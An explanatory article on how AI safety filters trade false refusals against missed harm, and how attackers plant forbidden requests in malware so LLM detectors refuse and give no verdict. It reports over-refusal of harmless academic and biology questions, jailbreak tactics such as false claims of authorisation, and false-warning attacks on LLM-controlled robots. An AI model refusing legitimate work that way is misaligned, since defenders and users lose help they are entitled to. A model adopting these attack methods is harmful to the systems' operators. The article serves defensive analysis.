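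The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a legitimate request and *M* the cost of letting a harmful one through. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *B* on average, and allowing it costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

Suppose letting one harmful request through does 100,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. The provider should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly every request it blocks near that threshold will be harmless.

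Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a user who barely bypasses the filter may get answers only to requests that were unlikely to do harm.

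*B* is mostly annoyance for someone using a chatbot, but a blocked request can let malware into a company whose detector fails open. The company suffers that harm and the provider may never hear about it, so the provider could easily set *B* too low.

Training a model to refuse involves the same trade-off as adding a filter. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests on Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

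### Why a low average rate can mislead

Providers usually publish refusal rates for ordinary traffic, and these can be very low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that refuses about one request in 2,000. Its predecessor, Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, was trained from a written set of rules. Anthropic reported that it cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

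Intervention rates can be much higher on particular subjects. Tech Jacks Solutions cites Anthropic's early estimate that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but comments that this average is of little use to people whose questions trigger the classifiers. In June 2026, an independent tester, seconds0, asked the model 120 harmless academic questions. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested several models on screening biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

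| Model or filter | Material | Blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Ordinary traffic | 0.38% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 | All sessions | Under 5% |
| Fable 5 | 120 harmless academic questions | 36% |
| Fable 5 | The school biology questions among them | 100% |
| Fable 5 | The maths, philosophy and econometrics questions | 0% |
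| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 120 questions | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 harmless biological sequences | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 100 sequences | 37% |

In a small test by seconds0, Opus 4.8 answered every academic question but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless sequences, so even one model's false-positive rate varies with the type of request. Anthropic has since retuned the biology filter.

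A published rate is an average over subjects:

overall rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *w* is each subject's share of the traffic and *f* is the filter's false-positive rate on that subject. Suppose 99.9% of requests concern safe subjects, which the filter never blocks, and 0.1% concern a sensitive subject, on which it wrongly blocks half. The overall false-positive rate is 0.05%. An attacker who puts the sensitive subject into every file raises that rate to 50%, a thousand times higher.

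Even the 50% figure may be too low for trigger text. It describes innocent requests on a sensitive subject, whereas trigger text is usually an openly forbidden request, which the filter's developers trained it to catch. If the filter ignores that the request is part of a file, it will block trigger text at a rate closer to its detection rate for real misuse. A filter that becomes better at recognising requests for weapons could then make a detector easier to disable. The two rates may still differ, because the rest of the file may lower the score, as perhaps happened with Azure's filter in the phishing tests.

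When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. By August 2026 it had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, retrained it, and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. It also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content. The change helped students and doctors a lot, but it probably didn't help a detector reading a file with a planted request for a biological weapon.

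### How refusals distort a detector's accuracy

In the *BioFirewall* test, Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and 18 of the 100 harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, respectively. Both models were therefore more likely to give no verdict on the material that a screener most needs to catch.

The study calculated each model's error rates only from the sequences it screened, leaving out its refusals. This can make a detector look much better than it is. If Opus 4.8 had correctly classified all 29 toxin stand-ins that it didn't refuse to screen, its detection rate by that method would have been 100%, even though it would have identified only 29 of the 100. An operator comparing models should ask for the number of refusals as well as the accuracy.

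A refusal from Opus 4.8 was moderate evidence of danger, because the model was about four times as likely to refuse a toxin stand-in as a harmless sequence. For Sonnet 5, the ratio was only about 1.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of its 200 sequences, so a defender could have avoided the refusals by choosing a different model from the same company, though it might have been less accurate.

### Blind spots or bad pipelines

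John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, argued in June 2026 that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers will find. Attackers can easily look for them, since anyone with an account can test what a commercial model refuses. Defenders also run into refusals when no attacker is trying to cause them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. In the study of a student cyber defence competition, older models refused about one request in eight.

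By Anthropic's own account, many of these refusals are mistakes. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign, as are log analysis and incident response. Anthropic says any blocks on benign work are probably false positives from the safety margin. Yet in the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

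Other specialists blame pipelines that treat a refusal as a pass. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Socket calls the planted text a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems". A detector that failed closed and ran other checks would be safe from every kind of missing verdict, including trained refusals and timeouts, which a looser filter would not prevent. The operator can also make that change without waiting for a provider to retrain anything.

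For automated scanners, this second argument is more convincing. A moderately looser filter would still block an open request for a nuclear weapon, because that request scores far above any threshold a provider would consider. Loosening the filter would mainly help with borderline material, such as malware that contains no trigger text. It could also make deliberate attacks a little harder by leaving attackers fewer subjects that trigger a refusal.

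But while a better pipeline keeps a refusal from letting malware in, it doesn't supply the analysis the model refused to give. An analyst who asks a model about an intrusion in progress has no pipeline to fix and needs an answer within minutes. Scott-Railton's argument is strongest in this case, because the refusal does harm even when everyone handles it correctly.

### The case for strict defaults

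In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes attackers using autonomous tools that defenders normally use to test their own security. The tools search for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly try weak passwords. Some attacks led to break-ins and disrupted victims' operations. The attackers didn't need new vulnerabilities, because AI can find in minutes an old weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

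The best argument for strict filters is that if these attacks are dangerous because they are fast, a model that makes everyone a little faster also helps the attackers. They need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to fix them all. A refused defender can often use another tool or apply for special access, but the victim of a successful attack may have no comparable remedy.

The NCSC's findings also show the limits of strict filters. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined their tools with cheap open models or bought access to AI services from illegal resellers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers were adapting and retraining open models. A commercial provider's filter has no effect on an open model running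 elsewhere. But attackers wouldn't buy from illegal resellers if they found commercial models useless, so strict filters on those models probably still prevent some harm.

Providers have their own reasons for caution. On 12 June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

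Anthropic then added a classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had given users no unique ability and the extra strictness seems to have added little direct protection. But one missed request had led to the suspension of a major product, while wrongly blocked malware scans never had. A provider in this position will tend to choose a low threshold for blocking, even if a higher one would be better for security overall.

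### Looser models for verified defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their safety filters strict by default and relax them for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "created friction for good-faith work". By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that was less likely to refuse security work and could examine compiled programs for signs of malware. The programme is now part of Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and similar research.

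Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, includes malware analysis. The other two cover authorised hacking, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest together with the US government. The table compares the tiers that suit a malware detector.

| | Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Defense Access (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults, companies and governments | Individuals and organisations on paid plans |
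| Main checks | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Identity or business registration, intended use and account security |
| Models with looser cyber safeguards | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, among others | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Safeguards outside cybersecurity | Stay on | Stay on |
| Use in a product for customers | Not allowed; a separate partner programme exists | Needs separate approval |

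An approved company may not be able to use the newest model with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI relaxes them on GPT-6.2 Astra only for organisations with Red access, not Blue, and Anthropic's list of covered models leaves out Fable. In both programmes, the customer also has to switch the access on, so an approved detector that calls a model through the wrong project will still be subject to the ordinary filters.

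Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defence. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. A company that scans packages for its own developers could apply for ordinary internal use, but a company that sells a scanner needs Anthropic's approval for that product. The seller's customers can't direct the model or read its raw output. OpenAI sends vendors to a partner programme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the programme lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products.

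### Why verified access may not stop trigger text

The Hades worm contained a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, and neither programme relaxes the safeguards against such requests. Anthropic says it adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards and that those in other fields, such as biology, apply in every tier. OpenAI says more generally that its other safeguards continue to apply, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks on both kinds of request. An approved defender could therefore submit the worm for analysis and still get no verdict.

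Verified access would help if the malware itself caused the refusal, or if the trigger text asked for help with hacking. But an attacker who knows about the programmes can choose another forbidden subject, such as biology. Anthropic has a separate programme with looser biology safeguards, but it is for life-science professionals, and a malware analyst would have no obvious reason to qualify.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company doesn't charge for a request that a cybersecurity classifier blocks before the model replies. It does charge if the biology classifier blocks the request at that stage, partly to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Under that rule, a defender would pay for a detector's request even if an attacker's planted text caused the block.

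Loosening the filters also doesn't stop the model itself from refusing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which OpenAI says removes its system-level cybersecurity filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and is available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

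The requests were for offensive work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how often a Blue customer can get malware analysed. It shows that removing a filter may change very little when the model's training also leads it to refuse. OpenAI tells approved customers to expect both system-level blocks and refusals by the model, for example when a request is too ambiguous to complete safely.

Trusted access also makes approved accounts valuable to attackers. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse. The Hades worm has already searched victims' computers for keys to AI coding tools, and a key stolen from an approved security team could also give the thief that team's looser safeguards. This helps explain why Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days, and why it will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

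### Running an open model locally

Some analysts prefer to run an open model on their own computers because no provider can then filter their prompts or suspend their account, and confidential files never leave the company. A local setup also stays the same until the analyst changes it, whereas a provider can change its filter at any time.

The main disadvantage of open models is that the best ones are some months behind the best commercial models and may be easier for an attacker to fool. In the phishing study, Llama 4 was easier to fool than GPT-5. Developers can weaken an open model's safety training to reduce its refusals, but they must then check that the altered model still classifies files correctly.

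For a company that scans thousands of packages, a local model is therefore probably more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

### Robots that stop for false warnings

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal studied a similar problem, in which a defence against false safety signals could also suppress the response to real ones. They simulated household robots controlled by language models. At each step, the model received a picture of the room, the current task and a transcript of the robot's microphone audio, and chose one of 25 actions. The attacker could add only a few words to the transcript, such as an order to stop or a false report of a hazard.

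The tests covered Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Averaged over all the phrases and prompts, the false warnings stopped the robots in 2% to 14% of trials, depending on the model and on how the sound reached it, but the rate was 98.3% in the worst case. Warnings that the model could check against the picture, such as a child approaching, rarely worked, while a warning about a fault inside the motor, which no camera would show, worked more often.

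Steinberg and Gal then compared seven system prompts. One told the model to trust the audio, and the others told it, for example, to distrust all audio, obey only a registered voice or look for visual confirmation. Every prompt that reduced the attack's success also weakened the response to real hazards, and the one most effective against the attack eliminated that response. A person shouting that someone's hand is caught in the machine may use the same words as an attacker with a hidden loudspeaker.

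With some defences, the robot kept acknowledging the warning or raised a false alarm instead of stopping, and the task still didn't get done. The defensive prompts also disrupted Qwen3-VL when there was no attack, with the model choosing a disruptive action in 10% to 60% of those trials, depending on the prompt.

A detector's operator is in a better position than the robot's because a detector never needs to fulfil a request in a file, whereas the robot has to take a spoken warning seriously in case it is true. The operator can therefore tell the model to ignore such requests without losing anything, as long as the model still reports them as evidence.

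A provider's safety filter receives the same forbidden request from people who want the help and from security detectors that are only quoting it. Making the filter ignore such requests would protect the detectors but also let misuse through.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the solution depends more on the system's design than on the prompt, and part of their data supports this. False warnings in the audio stopped the robots in 2% to 4% of trials when the operator's commands came through a separate text channel, and in 7% to 12% when the commands also came as audio.

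Removing the final stage of safety training from Qwen3-VL changed the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point, so that stage evidently wasn't the cause of the attack's success in this model. The result may not carry over to detectors, because a robot that stops for a plausible warning is following an instruction, while a detector given trigger text may be refusing to follow one.

### Judging the task as well as the text

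A filter could in principle allow a forbidden request when the task is only to classify the file that contains it, but it is hard to establish what the task is.

A written explanation in the prompt isn't enough, since people seeking forbidden help could write one too. Cisco Talos found attackers who told models in advance that everything they asked for was authorised, which sometimes worked. Others divided a risky job into small parts or described it with neutral verbs. Scott-Railton, quoted by The Washington Times, said models have to distinguish a real situation from role-play that hackers invent.

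The provider could instead put the exemption in a separate setting of the API request, available only to verified accounts. Text in a file can't change it. Daybreak already uses such a setting to loosen cybersecurity safeguards for a single request. A similar setting could mark one part of the prompt as material under inspection, and the filter would then treat forbidden content there as expected.

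Limiting the model's replies would make the exemption much safer. If the model could answer only "malicious", "benign" or "not analysed", an attacker who asked for weapons instructions would get back only one of those labels. Each reply would carry at most about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), so 1,000 replies would carry at most about 200 bytes, roughly two lines of text.

Some abuse would still be possible. An expert could use a single label to check whether a particular plan would work. Malware authors could also keep changing and resubmitting their programs until the verdict was "benign". The provider would have to monitor these accounts and limit how many near-identical files they could submit. An operator that also wanted an explanation could request it separately with the normal filters on.

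Newer filters could allow a fuller reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* judges a reply in the context of the conversation. According to Anthropic, a lightweight probe first checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, then a more powerful classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges. The system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23% for the first version. The second classifier could check whether the reply gives any forbidden help. A correct malware report would usually pass this check, even if it described a planted request for a weapon. An attacker would then try to get the help disguised as part of the report, so the classifier would have to examine the report's details as well as its format.

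A provider could measure both errors before offering such an exemption. It would first plant the same forbidden requests in real malware samples and count how often the detector still gave no verdict. A red team (testers who play the attacker) would then try to use the exemption to get forbidden help. Loosening the filter for detectors would be justified if missing verdicts became much rarer and the red team got nothing it could not already find elsewhere.
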